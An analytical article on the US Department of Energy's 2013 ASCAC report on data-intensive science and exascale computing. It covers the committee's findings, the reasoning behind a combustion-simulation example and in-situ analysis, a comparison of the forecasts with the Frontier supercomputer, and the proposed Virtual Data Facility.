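# The 2013 ASCAC Report on Data-Intensive Science and Exascale Computing

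## What the committee was asked and what it recommended

The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC) was a panel of outside experts who advised the US Department of Energy on scientific computing. In March 2013, one of its subcommittees finished *Synergistic Challenges in Data-Intensive Science and Exascale Computing*. The report covered how to build and use exascale computers, which perform 10^18 operations per second, and how to handle the data from particle colliders, X-ray sources, gene sequencers and simulations. Work on these two problems had developed largely separately. The subcommittee concluded that the difficulty of moving data limited both, and that the department could often meet both needs with the same investment.

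The department's Office of Science funds basic research in fields from nuclear physics to biology, and runs large instruments for visiting scientists. Its computing programme, Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), pays for research in applied mathematics and computer science. ASCR also supports supercomputers at the Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories, and ESnet, the network that carries scientific data between the department's sites. ASCAC dated from August 1999, and its chair in 2013 was Roscoe Giles, an engineering professor at Boston University. In his *Testimony* to Congress, Giles (2013) explained that members served without pay, met in public and answered formal requests, known as charges, from the director of the Office of Science. *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that in September 2025 the department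 replaced ASCAC and five sister committees with a single Office of Science Advisory Committee.

In early 2013, Argonne's Mira computer had a peak speed of 10^16 operations per second, according to ASCAC's *Final Minutes* (2013) of its March meeting. An exascale machine, at 10^18, would be a hundred times faster. The subcommittee also used a looser term, "extreme-scale", for a system of any size built with exascale technologies, such as chips with hundreds of cores. A single rack of those chips beside an X-ray detector would count as extreme-scale, though it would be far slower than an exascale machine. "Data-intensive science" meant research in which the hard part is collecting, moving and analysing data, whether from an instrument or a simulation.

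### The charge

William Brinkman, who directed the Office of Science, made the request in a letter to Giles on 25 July 2012 (Brinkman 2012). He was concerned that managing and moving data in an exascale computer would probably need a good deal of research money, and that the office's instruments were producing more data. The Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser in California, already generated several petabytes a year (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). Brinkman expected hundreds of petabytes a year from the National Synchrotron Light Source II, then under construction in New York. New genomics technologies were also producing more data.

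He asked ASCAC to form a subcommittee to look for "potential synergies" between the two problems and identify the investments "most likely to positively impact" both the exascale goals and the data-intensive research programmes, including data management at new facilities. He wanted preliminary comments by November and a final report by 30 March 2013. His stated reason was that the office had to get the most out of limited federal money.

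Brinkman mentioned differences as well as similarities between data-intensive science and exascale computing, but he specifically asked the subcommittee to find investments that would help both. That wording shaped the answer, because it gave the subcommittee little reason to dwell on cases where money for one would do nothing for the other.

### Members, methods and scope

Vivek Sarkar, a computer scientist at Rice University, chaired the nine-member subcommittee. The other members were Jacqueline Chen and Bruce Hendrickson of Sandia National Laboratories, Alok Choudhary of Northwestern University, Stuart Feldman of Google, Chris Johnson of the University of Utah, Richard Mount of SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, Victoria White of Fermilab and Dean Williams of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Sarkar, Chen, White and Williams also sat on ASCAC itself. The subcommittee read workshop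 reports, drew on public presentations and heard from nine experts in conference calls. Eight of the experts worked for ASCR or one of the department's laboratories, and the ninth was Giles.

Several of the cases came from the members' own research. Chen worked in combustion, one of the examples, and gave ASCAC a separate talk about it on the day the committee voted. Choudhary had co-written the 2006 study that provided the main evidence that data analysis strains a computer differently from other work. The study used MineBench, a set of data-mining programs for testing machines, which made 1.10 references to data for every instruction completed, against 0.48 to 0.81 for four older sets of test programs. What the MineBench programs needed was also missing from the processor's second-level cache, a small fast memory, at least twice as often. The subcommittee called the study preliminary but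 inferred that exascale machines would need more flexible memory. Members could describe the cases they knew first-hand in detail, but nobody had chosen the cases as a representative sample, and the subcommittee acknowledged that its set of fields might be incomplete.

Those fields were high energy physics, climate, combustion, biology and genomics, light sources and neutron science. The subcommittee considered only the areas of the Office of Science's mission where big data and exascale computing overlapped. It left out cyber defence and did not try to cover commercial data. Brinkman had set no time frame, so the members chose about ten years because the department's roadmap put the first exascale capability at around 2022. They also gave some attention to the next five years, which would affect the route to exascale, and treated anything twenty years out as secondary.

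### The fourth paradigm and the growth-rate argument

The subcommittee placed its case in a short history of scientific method. Theory and experiment were the original ways of making discoveries, and large computer simulations became a third in the twentieth century. The "fourth paradigm" is searching very large data sets for patterns. In this account, scientists collect data, organise them, mine them for relationships and use the results to plan the next experiment or simulation. The subcommittee treated a supercomputer as another instrument in that cycle, like a detector, because simulations also produce data that somebody has to process and interpret. This similarity makes it natural to look for tools that work for both.

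The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was the extreme example. Its two largest detectors produced signals at rates equivalent to petabytes per second, but a major experiment could afford to store only about one gigabyte (10^9 bytes) per second, or some 10 petabytes a year. Physicists discarded nearly all of this data within moments of recording it. The subcommittee wrote that they did so because storage was limited, and that they risked losing something they had not thought to look for.

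The subcommittee used a chart from Kathy Yelick, a computer scientist at Lawrence Berkeley, to show that other fields were following the same trend. The chart compares the growth of data from detectors and gene sequencers with the growth of processor and memory capacity between 2010 and 2015. The rates compound, so a quantity growing at an annual rate r is (1 + r)^5 times its original size after five years.

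| | Growth per year | Size after five years (2010 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector data | 72% | about 15 |
| Sequencer data | 60% | about 10.5 |
| Processor capacity | 36% | about 4.7 |
| Memory capacity | 20% | about 2.5 |

At these rates, detector data per unit of processor capacity would roughly triple in five years, and data per unit of memory would grow sixfold. Over the ten years the subcommittee considered, the two ratios would grow by factors of about 10 and 37. The subcommittee concluded that most sciences would become data-intensive by the time exascale machines arrived, even those with no serious data problem in 2013.

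The chart's trend is believable, but its numbers deserve little weight. Sarkar's slides for the committee, *ASCAC Subcommittee on Synergistic Challenges in Data-Intensive Science and Exascale Computing* (2013), labelled the chart "notional". An earlier draft of ASCAC's *Synergistic Challenges in Data-Intensive Science and Exascale Computing* (2013), dated 28 February, had a different chart in the same place, with a vertical axis that ran to 60 instead of 18. A laboratory can also buy more processors, so the trend points to rising spending more than a hard limit. The ASCAC minutes misreport the four rates as increases in the *costs* of memory, processors, sequencers and detectors, when the chart shows growth in data and capacity.

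### Findings and recommendations

The subcommittee reached four findings:

1. Some investments can serve both fields. Better memory systems, processors that spend less energy on moving data, faster networks and new algorithms would help with exascale simulations and with data from instruments.
2. Exascale simulations need a new kind of workflow, because scientists will have to do part of the analysis while the data are still in the computer's memory (in-situ analysis). This changes the mix of work that a supercomputer has to handle.
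3. Scientists with large data sets urgently need a simpler workflow, meaning the chain of steps by which they produce, move, analyse and store data.
4. The department needs more people with training in both exascale and data-intensive computing.

Three recommendations followed:

1. The Office of Science should give high priority to investments that benefit both fields.
2. ASCR should give high priority to research and other investments that simplify the workflow and make scientists more productive. The subcommittee encouraged a proposal for a shared Virtual Data Facility. It also wanted reusable analysis software and new proxy applications, which are small programs that imitate large scientific codes and help engineers design computers.
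3. ASCR should adjust its fellowships, career awards and grants so that more people learn both kinds of computing.

The first finding depends largely on the word "extreme-scale". The subcommittee wrote that experiments as well as simulations would require investment in exascale systems or, "more generally", in extreme-scale ones. It conceded that one stage of data analysis at an instrument might not need exascale power. Its main claim was that the instrument's owners would want the same components as exascale computers, which an industry able to build those computers would have to make in volume. The subcommittee offered no market figures to support this forecast. It also expected the earliest exascale machines to follow designs made for heavy computation, which suited simulation better than data analysis.

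The evidence for the third finding was more everyday. Many visitors to the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne, still brought their own storage devices to collect their results, and many analysed the data by hand. Software already automated most of the chain at the collider, but physicists still took shifts to check and repair it.

### The training recommendation

In older projects, one group could run the simulation and another could analyse the output afterwards, so a scientist needed expertise in only one. The subcommittee thought this division would stop working once computation and analysis had to be designed together. It asked ASCR to train people in both through existing fellowships, early-career awards and research grants.

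The subcommittee's main example was the Computational Science Graduate Fellowship, which supports doctoral students who use high-performance computing. More than 600 people applied each year for 20 or fewer places, an acceptance rate of about 3 per cent. The subcommittee judged that the programme could grow considerably without losing quality. It also wanted a separate fellowship in high-performance computer science, covering large-scale data analysis, visualisation and data management, because an earlier one run by three of the department's weapons laboratories had closed. For people already working, it suggested more courses like the two-week summer school that Argonne was about to hold for the first time.

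The case based on figures for the department's Early Career Research Program is weaker. Over three years the programme drew more than 3,700 proposals and made 200 awards, of which 18, or 9 per cent, went to ASCR researchers. That share does not by itself show neglect, because the subcommittee did not report how many of the proposals came from ASCR's fields. In the 2013 round, 75 of about 770 did, or just under 10 per cent, according to the ASCAC minutes. If earlier rounds were similar, ASCR researchers were winning roughly their share, and a larger programme would help them only in proportion.

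The fellowship has grown since then. It took 26 students in 2020 (insideHPC, *Class of 26 joins DOE Computational Science Graduate Fellowship*, 2020), a record 40 in 2024 (Department of Energy, *Program Trains Future Leaders in High Performance Computing*, 2024), 30 in 2025 (Department of Energy, 2025) and 29 in 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026). It also has a second track for students of mathematics, statistics and computer science whose research advances high-performance computing itself (Department of Energy, 2026). That track comes close to the separate fellowship the subcommittee wanted, though it is unclear whether the 2013 recommendation influenced it.

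### The vote

ASCAC discussed the report in Washington on 5 March 2013. A draft from five days earlier still had "TO BE COMPLETED" under every heading of its conclusion. Sarkar presented the findings, and members suggested mostly minor changes.

Susan Graham said that "higher" priority in the recommendations should read "high". The ASCAC minutes give no reason, but "higher" could imply that something else should rank lower. Marjory Blumenthal found the discussion of workflow too scattered and diluted for such an important subject.

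Vincent Chan asked whether the department could use technology that companies such as Google had already developed, and who should take the lead in developing the rest. Sarkar replied that Google had come up often in the subcommittee's discussions of data volumes. He said its work on data management was very relevant, but less so where data met exascale computing, because the requirements there were more specialised. Chan wanted a short paragraph to make the division clear, and the final ASCAC report has several that were not in the draft. The subcommittee advised the department to use cloud computing and other commercial methods where they fitted, and to adapt them where science differed. It gave three differences: experiments need data reduction in real time, their data arrive in intense bursts, and some scientific data originate inside a supercomputer. This answers Chan's question in outline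 but does not list which technologies to buy and which to build.

The last substantial request concerned research on analysis methods. David Brown of Lawrence Berkeley, speaking from the floor, said that existing algorithms could not handle emerging problems. Giles asked whether the report should cover the underlying research on analytics, Sarkar agreed that the report could do more, and Juan Meza proposed adding the word "research" to the recommendations. The final version includes that word in its second recommendation and adds a section on scalable analysis software.

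The committee then accepted the report unanimously, subject to minor changes. Thirteen members took part, four of them by telephone. Four of the thirteen had helped write the report.

### The House hearing

Giles took the report to Congress eleven weeks later, on 22 May 2013, when he testified before the energy subcommittee of the House science committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *America's Next Generation Supercomputer*, 2013). Two of the other witnesses came from the Argonne and Lawrence Livermore laboratories. The members were discussing a draft bill to set up an exascale programme. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the bill would create partnerships between laboratories and industry, and would require a plan from the department that addressed priorities when budgets were tight.

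Giles submitted the report with his testimony and reproduced its findings and recommendations. He then supported the bill with the report's argument that many fields, "particularly data intensive sciences", would benefit from technologies developed on the way to an exascale machine. This helped a programme that had few supporters. In March Barbara Helland, ASCR's acting head, had told ASCAC that Senate staff wanted concrete examples of what exascale would do for jobs and colleges, and that her office had only anecdotes. Giles also asked the House members to give more attention to training, and called the graduate fellowship a model to keep within ASCR and build upon.

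### No costs and no ranking

The report's main weakness is that it doesn't rank its recommendations or estimate their costs. Brinkman had asked which investments were most likely to help, given limited money. The subcommittee answered with broad categories, one of which covered memory, processors, networks, algorithms and software, nearly all of what ASCR already funded. An official who could fund only one new project in 2014 could not have used the report to choose it.

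On the morning of the vote, Helland told the committee that automatic federal spending cuts would reduce ASCR's budget to $418 million, from $441 million the year before. She expected delays in university grants that could affect as many as 60 graduate students. The department's exascale initiative still had no funding of its own.

The subcommittee wrote that other studies were already setting priorities across the Office of Science, and gave a recent review of facilities as an example. That division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves a gap, because ASCAC's part in the review covered computing centres and networks but not research grants, software or fellowships. Giles, who led that part, also told the House members that the department had specifically not asked his group to rank the facilities. The group graded each one for impact and readiness, and gave all four the top grade for impact.

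## A combustion simulation too large to save

The subcommittee's most detailed example of a data problem inside a supercomputer was a simulation of fuel burning in an engine. The engine ignites its mixture of fuel and air by compressing it, without a spark. This design could combine the efficiency of a diesel with lower emissions, but the moment of ignition depends on the fuel's chemistry. Engineers had few reliable models of how turbulence and chemical reactions affect each other under these conditions, so researchers wanted to simulate both in fine detail.

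ASCAC estimated what one such run would require on an exascale computer. The program would divide the gas into a grid of 10^12 points and store more than 100 variables at each to describe the chemistry of a biofuel. It would need about 3 petabytes of memory and take 1.2 million time steps to cover 6 milliseconds in the engine. It would produce 1 petabyte of raw output every half hour and an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) in total.

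Some arithmetic that the subcommittee left out makes the difficulty clearer. A scientific program normally stores a number in 8 bytes, so one snapshot of the gas takes up at least

10^12 points × 100 variables × 8 bytes = 8 × 10^14 bytes = 0.8 petabytes.

At 1 petabyte every half hour, writing an exabyte takes 500 hours, or about three weeks. The computer therefore completes a time step every 1.5 seconds. An exabyte holds 1,250 snapshots, about one for every 960 steps. Saving every step would require about 960 exabytes of storage.

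So even the exabyte of saved data leaves out about 999 of every 1,000 steps. The saved snapshots are almost 5 microseconds apart in the engine's simulated time, but combustion scientists want to follow brief events such as ignition and extinction from beginning to end. The subcommittee thought they could do this properly only while the data were still in memory.

### Analysing the data in memory

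The usual practice in 2013 was to write raw data to disk and analyse it later. With in-situ analysis, the program examines a snapshot while it is still in memory, saves a smaller result, such as statistics or the outline of a flame, and lets later steps overwrite the rest. Researchers had done this in particular cases for two decades, but it had not become routine. It requires analysis code that fits the simulation's data structures and runs on as many processors as the simulation, without adding to the computer's failures.

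Analysis also takes memory, processor time and network capacity from the simulation. Combustion solvers spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, while many analysis programs do little arithmetic but make many branching decisions. The workload of these analysis programs depends on where the flames are, so some processors can be overloaded while others are idle. ASCAC still considered the approach viable because most analyses need less computation than the simulation.

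The people planning a run can put the analysis in several places:

- On the same cores as the simulation. The simulation can use the whole machine, but it has to stop while the analysis runs, and the analysis may push its data out of the fast cache memory.
- On a few dedicated cores in each node (a node is one of the many linked computers that make up a supercomputer). The simulation can continue, but with fewer cores.
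- On separate nodes, which receive the data over the machine's internal network. This is in-transit analysis. It leaves the simulation's cores alone but can congest the network.

In every case, scientists have to decide before the run what is worth keeping. Someone who thinks of a new question a year later can go back to the saved data but cannot recover what the program overwrote. The subcommittee left open whether people would be able to explore the data during a run.

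Combustion suits in-situ analysis because usually only the team that ran the simulation needs the results. In climate science and cosmology, many researchers around the world use the same output and compare it with observations. ASCAC accepted that those fields would have to store much more of their output, including raw data.

### The test on Jaguar

The subcommittee's main evidence that this could work came from Jaguar, a Cray supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Researchers ran S3D, a combustion solver, with three proxy applications that imitated common kinds of analysis. They used 4,896 cores: 4,480 for the simulation and in-situ work, 256 for in-transit work, and 160 for scheduling and moving data.

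The researchers split each analysis in two. The simulation's cores did the part that needed only nearby data, then sent reduced results to the in-transit cores, which combined them. This combining step scales badly because it needs data from the whole grid. Moving it off the simulation's cores let them analyse the data more often without slowing the solver.

The analysis used 416 cores, or 8.5 per cent of the total, which did no simulation. The test grid of 1,600 × 1,372 × 430 had about 944 million points, roughly a thousandth of the number in the exascale case. The subcommittee's estimate of 5 × 10^11 processor-hours for the engine run implies a billion cores working for 500 hours, some 200,000 times as many cores as in the test. The Jaguar test showed that the division of labour was practical with 2012-era computing, but not how the global part would behave on an exascale machine.

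ASCAC wanted more proxy applications partly because some analyses treat each grid point separately and should scale easily, while others require communication across the whole machine.

### Triggers and filters at the collider

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider had long faced a similar choice. They select data close to the detector, a practice the subcommittee called near-sensor computing. Within moments, a trigger selects which collisions to record, and filters then reduce the remaining data.

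One filter removes readings too weak to indicate a charged particle. Most of these are noise. But a free quark, which nobody has observed, might deposit only 11 per cent of the energy of a normal charged particle, so the filter would probably hide a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. After the first selection, hundreds of gigabytes per second still flow to thousands of computers, which look for patterns and choose the collisions to keep. Each physics group has a quota of collisions per second and supplies its own selection program.

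The subcommittee gave inconsistent figures for the overall reduction. It described a million-fold reduction in one chapter, but in another it wrote that physicists discard all but 0.001 per cent of the data, which is a 100,000-fold reduction. The million-fold figure better fits the rates the subcommittee gave elsewhere, since going from 1 petabyte per second to 1 gigabyte per second is a factor of a million.

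ASCAC proposed the same pattern for simulations. An event such as ignition could act as a trigger, and filters could summarise the region around it. This is a sound argument for sharing methods between the two fields, and *Big Data and Extreme-Scale Computing* (Andre, Antoniu and colleagues, 2018) also treated data reduction as common to instruments and large simulations. The argument for sharing equipment is weaker, because a collider's first triggers often use custom electronics and its filters do not compete with the collisions for power or memory, as in-situ analysis does with the simulation. ASCAC also noted that the collider's own simulation and reconstruction software did not suit graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many identical calculations at once.

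### The case for shared hardware

The hardware argument, that both kinds of work spend much of their time and energy moving data, predated the subcommittee. A presentation to ASCAC (2012), given three weeks after Brinkman's letter, included the claim that exascale hardware trends affected data-intensive science, in many cases more than they affected heavy computation.

The subcommittee used the MineBench comparison to show that data mining is unusual, but in the same comparison, data-mining programs used the bus, the connection between the processor and memory, about as often as floating-point programs did (0.037 and 0.034 times per instruction, respectively). The floating-point programs are the closest of the four groups to scientific simulation, so this similarity supports the case for common hardware better than the count of data references that the subcommittee emphasised.

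Energy was the stronger part of the argument. With 2013 technology, moving a bit off a chip took nearly 100 times as much power as moving it within the chip. A 2008 study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, had concluded that data movement would use more of an exascale computer's power than calculation would. Any technology that kept data closer to the processor would therefore help both fields.

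ASCAC also gave an economic reason. Supercomputing was too small a business to determine what processor and memory companies developed, so it would have to adapt products designed for larger markets. Most of the computing industry was concentrating on data, so the subcommittee expected useful advances from that work and hoped that comparatively small investments would make them suitable for science.

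### Two separate ecosystems

Two fields can have similar needs and still be unable to use the same system. Andre and colleagues, including Alok Choudhary of the subcommittee, argued in 2018 that simulation and data analysis had diverged. Scientists had built simulation software over about four decades, while the newer data-analysis tools came largely from internet companies and other developers processing business and social-network data.

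The two groups had different programming tools, storage systems, and ways of sharing a machine and handling failures. A typical simulation centre ran scheduled jobs in Fortran or C++ on a fast specialised network, while data analysts used cloud services and programs such as Hadoop on ordinary servers. Chips that suited both would not remove these differences. Andre and colleagues also thought merging the two would leave another problem unsolved, because much of the growth in data was at instruments and sensors far from any large computing centre.

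The 2013 subcommittee still wanted convergence and recommended common standards, but the separation has lasted. The ASCR Facilities Software Task Force's *Post Exascale Software in the ASCR Facilities Ecosystem* (2025) listed differences between cloud and supercomputer software among the department's main technical gaps, and found that these differences made it harder to move new scientific applications from one to the other. The subcommittee had advised using cloud methods where they fitted, but it underestimated how much work the software would take.

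### The forecasts against Frontier

Exascale computing arrived in 2022, about the date projected in the 2013 roadmap. Oak Ridge's Frontier reached 1.102 × 10^18 operations per second that June, according to Holmen's *Frontier Exascale Architecture AMD MI250x and HPE Slingshot* (2024). Argonne's Aurora has since reached exascale too.

Exascale computing needed much less power than feared. ASCAC cited the DARPA study's warning that an exascale machine built by extrapolating existing technology would consume several hundred megawatts. *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the machine's architecture, gives a lower range from the same study, 68 to 155 megawatts per exaflop (10^18 operations per second), against a target of 20. Frontier used 21.1 megawatts in its first ranked benchmark run, or about 19 per exaflop, though Holmen lists 29 megawatts for the system.

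GPUs accounted for much of the difference. The subcommittee had doubted that GPU programming methods could make a single job a thousand times more parallel with acceptable energy use. Frontier's 37,632 GPUs provide over 99 per cent of its arithmetic speed. Each GPU has 220 compute units, and each unit runs 64 threads, so Frontier can run about 530 million threads at once. Each thread can perform two operations per clock cycle.

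The engine simulation can serve as a test of Frontier's memory and storage. *Frontier Overview* (Papatheodore, 2023) gives the total memory, and *Frontier* gives the disk capacity and the measured write speed for large files.

| | Engine simulation | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3 petabytes | about 10.4 petabytes, half of it attached to the GPUs |
| Disk space | 1,000 petabytes | 679 petabytes |
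| Writing speed, one step in 960 | about 0.56 terabytes per second | 4.3 terabytes per second |
| Writing speed, every step | about 530 terabytes per second | 4.3 terabytes per second |

The simulation would fit in Frontier's memory. If it ran at the pace ASCAC assumed, it would produce a snapshot every 24 minutes, and Frontier could write each one in about three minutes. But the snapshots would fill the disks after 340 hours, even if they held nothing else. Saving every step would need more than 120 times the measured write speed. The subcommittee was right that a scientist could not save this simulation in enough detail to study brief events afterwards.

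The forecast was less accurate for supercomputing as a whole, since Frontier's storage figures do not suggest that exascale computing made in-situ analysis a general necessity. Records from Frontier's two predecessors showed that 90 per cent of applications wrote data equal to no more than 15 per cent of the GPUs' memory per hour. On Frontier that is about 0.78 petabytes, close to one engine snapshot, and the machine can store it in three minutes. The architects expected most programs to spend less than 5 per cent of their time reading and writing. Applications may have written so little partly because researchers learn not to save what a machine cannot hold. Even so, most users could continue to save data and analyse it later. Research on in-situ analysis continued, and *Performance Analysis, Design Considerations, and Applications of Extreme-Scale In Situ Infrastructures*, presented at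 a 2016 supercomputing conference, addressed the widening gap between calculation and storage.

Scientists also need recent snapshots to restart a simulation after a failure. Frontier's early failure rate was not much better than one interruption every four hours. At that rate, a 500-hour run on the whole machine would stop about 125 times. Flash drives inside the nodes can write at a combined 39.5 terabytes per second, fast enough to save an engine snapshot in about 20 seconds. ASCAC had anticipated this use of fast storage near the processors. Unlike a scientific archive, a restart file can be overwritten once a newer one exists.

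The hardware that the subcommittee named as promising had mixed success. One example was the Hybrid Memory Cube, a stack of memory chips that could also do some processing. The consortium behind it advertised 15 times the performance of the standard memory of the day, with 70 per cent less power. Frontier uses a different kind of stacked memory, high-bandwidth memory, placed close to the GPU. This met the need for speed and lower power but was expensive. Frontier's architects estimated that memory of all kinds made up over a quarter of the machine's cost.

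ASCAC also hoped that phase-change memory would outlast flash, which wears out with use. Frontier uses flash for speed and hard drives for capacity. Silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data to and from chips, was supposed to make optical links practical over short distances. Frontier has optical cables between its groups of nodes, but optical links were already common at that distance in 2013. The general forecast about moving data was sound, but the predictions about these particular technologies were less accurate.

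### AI chips and 64-bit arithmetic

Artificial intelligence is the larger market that now shapes computer hardware. AI chips have very fast memory, which suits simulations, but they devote more and more of their arithmetic to short, imprecise numbers. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, to keep small errors from building up. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) notes that some AI processors do not support 64-bit arithmetic.

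*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) compares two new chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin can perform 33 trillion native 64-bit operations per second, and AMD's MI455X can perform 5 trillion. Each GPU in Frontier, a machine from 2022, has a peak of about 48 trillion. All six authors work for AMD, which has a commercial interest in the question, but AMD's own MI455X has the lowest figure of the three.

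The loss may not slow a program that does little arithmetic on each piece of data, because such a program spends its time waiting for memory. To find the limit, Świrydowicz and colleagues divided each chip's 64-bit speed by its memory speed. The result is 1.5 operations per byte for Vera Rubin and 0.21 for the MI455X. Any calculation that needs more operations per byte is limited by arithmetic instead. Of the 131 pieces of scientific code they had measured on an older AMD chip, about 50 would exceed the limit on Vera Rubin and roughly 100 on the MI455X. These would not necessarily run slower than before, since the new memory is faster, but they could not use all of that speed.

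Chipmakers' main answer is to emulate 64-bit arithmetic on the low-precision units designed for AI. The Ozaki scheme splits a table of 64-bit numbers into several tables of shorter ones, multiplies those on the AI units and combines the results. A later version multiplies remainders instead and reconstructs the full answer from them. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues for replacing 64-bit hardware with emulation, partly because the low-precision units otherwise sit idle during a simulation. Nvidia added the method to its mathematical library in October 2025.

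Emulation works well for large, dense matrix multiplications. In tests by Świrydowicz and colleagues, one common version outperformed native arithmetic on Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355X once the matrices reached about 4,096 rows and columns. It needed up to three times as much memory for the largest matrices and, unlike native 64-bit arithmetic, lost accuracy when the numbers within a matrix differed enormously in size. The bigger limitation is that most simulations do other kinds of arithmetic. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that emulation suits less than 10 per cent of scientific computing.

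The engine simulation probably falls outside that share. Programs that model flowing gas typically update each grid point from its neighbours, and emulated matrix multiplication helps little with that work. ASCAC described combustion solvers as usually limited by memory speed, so AI chips could still help them, provided enough native 64-bit arithmetic remains. The subcommittee correctly expected supercomputing to depend on a larger market, but did not consider that this market might stop paying for the arithmetic that simulations need. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, the department's AI-for-science programme, the Genesis Mission, has named Ozaki emulation as its fallback for 64-bit accuracy on AI-oriented hardware. That fallback would leave most of the calculation in a simulation like the engine's without a substitute for native 64-bit arithmetic.

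## From the Virtual Data Facility to the High Performance Data Facility

Many visitors to the Advanced Photon Source carried their data home on personal drives, which was becoming impractical by 2013. The facility supplies X-rays to about 65 beamlines, the stations where scientists examine their samples. One imaging beamline could already produce a terabyte (10^12 bytes) a day. The visitors came from fields as different as palaeontology and materials science, and often knew little about supercomputers. ASCAC found that they had no standard way of processing their data. The facility concentrated on keeping its X-rays in use, which made it hard to justify spending on software for visitors.

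The Linac Coherent Light Source was newer and offered central storage. It kept data for two years in about 2.5 petabytes of space and for five days in a 50-terabyte cache. Users managed their files through a website and could copy them to tape. ASCAC took this as a good sign for a shared data facility. But at the several petabytes a year that Brinkman had cited, the storage would fill in about a year, so much of the data would have to move to tape before the two years were up. Software for analysing the data also lagged behind the tools for storing it.

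### Faster results from neutron experiments

The Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge fires neutrons at materials to find out how their atoms are arranged and how they move. It supported about 500 experiments a year, and its instruments could detect more than 10^14 neutrons in that time. Scientists went through three stages to get a result:

1. They recorded the position and arrival time of each neutron, along with conditions such as temperature and pressure.
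2. They converted these readings into physical quantities, such as energy and momentum, and corrected for errors from the instrument.
3. They compared the results with models of the material, which often required simulations.

The second and third stages could take hours or days. This delayed the experiment, because scientists often needed the result to decide what to measure next.

A project called ADARA (Accelerating Data Acquisition, Reduction and Analysis) dealt with the second stage. Its software processed readings as they streamed from the detector, a form of near-sensor computing, so users could see their results during the experiment. Work that had taken hours now took minutes. ADARA did less for the third stage, where ASCAC thought timely simulations could require speedups of up to 1,000 times.

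Users also needed somewhere to analyze their data. At earlier neutron sources, they could take it home and process it on a modest workstation, but by 2013 nearly all of them depended on Oak Ridge's data systems even after leaving. A scientist who had studied a material with neutrons at Oak Ridge and X-rays at Argonne had nowhere to compare the two datasets. This problem was ASCAC's best argument for a shared facility, because neither laboratory could solve it by buying more disks.

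### What to keep

A shared facility would also need rules about what to store. ASCAC divided scientific data into four kinds:

- Observations of events that will not happen again, such as a supernova. Scientists normally keep these indefinitely.
- Data from experiments that nobody expects to repeat, as in much of particle physics. These are worth keeping for the foreseeable future, although a much better experiment occasionally makes them obsolete.
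- Data from repeatable experiments, including much of the work at light and neutron sources. Here the choice depends on whether storage costs less than repeating the experiment.
- Simulation output and data derived from other data. The same comparison applies, but scientists often keep more than they need because they doubt they could get the money to run the calculation again.

Storage had been getting cheaper for decades, so the subcommittee reasoned that any data worth keeping for a few years might as well be kept permanently. The growth of new data supports this. If detector data grew by 72 per cent a year, as in the subcommittee's chart, all data more than three years old would take up only about 27 per cent as much space as the current year's data.

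Keeping the data usable is harder. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people and programs have done to them since. Without it, scientists may be unable to recreate a derived data set, so they dare not delete it. Raw readings from a modern detector are also meaningless without the software that interprets them, and sometimes without the knowledge of dozens of people. ASCAC warned that preserving original data would take planning from the start and a significant share of an experiment's resources. It found that scientists had adopted rigorous record-keeping only in some areas.

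### Who proposed the Virtual Data Facility

The idea for the Virtual Data Facility (VDF) came from outside the subcommittee that wrote the data report. The managers of ASCR's computing centres were already considering it, and discussed it at a planning meeting on 30 January 2013. A second ASCAC group, which was reviewing facilities under Giles, attended that meeting. Barbara Helland had asked this group to assess three upgrades: the leadership computers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, the ESnet network, and the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) at Berkeley Lab. In a statement dated 21 March, ASCAC (2013) proposed the VDF as a fourth facility. The data report followed nine days later and endorsed the "recent proposal" as part of its second recommendation. Jacqueline Chen served on both groups.

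The plan was to add storage and analysis systems at Argonne, Oak Ridge and NERSC, and connect them through ESnet. Scientists from any Office of Science programme would use the systems at all three centres through a single access layer. The facility was "virtual" because users would see one service instead of three. Giles's group expected that using existing centres would save money and produce early results. NERSC already had some results from its work with the Joint Genome Institute, the department's gene-sequencing centre.

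The statement gave the VDF an A for impact, meaning "absolutely central" to world-leading science. For readiness, it gave the VDF a B+ for 2014 to 2017 and a C for 2018 to 2024. A B meant that engineers had significant problems to solve before construction, and a C meant that nobody had fully defined what the facility should do. The group considered the necessary software "formidable and relatively unexplored". The minutes of the March meeting give the near-term readiness grade as B. A draft of the statement, which ASCAC (2013) dated 28 February, may explain the difference because its table has a B+ but its text has a 2, apparently equivalent to a B.

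The two groups also disagreed about how fast data would grow. Giles's group cited an estimate that output from gene sequencers would grow about 50-fold between 2010 and 2015. The chart in the data report implied about 10.5-fold growth over the same period.

ASCAC endorsed the VDF twice in nine days without specifying its capacity, its cost or who would run it, partly because the two groups each left the details to the other. Giles's group expected the data report to guide the long-term plan, while the data subcommittee had deliberately left facilities to Giles's group. The only clue to the cost was in the request for the facilities review, where Brinkman told committees to add only projects that needed at least $100 million.

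### Questions from the committee

ASCAC members raised several of these gaps on 5 March, according to the minutes. Susan Graham asked whether the department meant to make its data public. Giles said that it did, but that there was no good plan for who would have access or who would pay. Dean Williams thought the facility would need long-term funding, perhaps from the other Office of Science programmes. Giles agreed that the projects or facilities that used it should pay, rather than ASCR. Vincent Chan pointed out that scientists would want the right to publish first from their own data.

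Gwendolyn Huntoon asked whether the data might become too large to move, and Giles said that his group had not considered it. This was a serious omission. According to the statement, a large facility could produce at most about 10 petabytes a year. ESnet had just upgraded its network to 100 gigabits per second, which could carry that much data in about nine days. An exabyte would take two and a half years. The data subcommittee also expected some future light sources to produce a terabyte per second, or 8,000 gigabits per second. That is 80 times ESnet's speed in 2013 and 20 times the 400 gigabits per second planned for its next upgrade, so the network could not carry a continuous stream from such a light source even after the upgrade.

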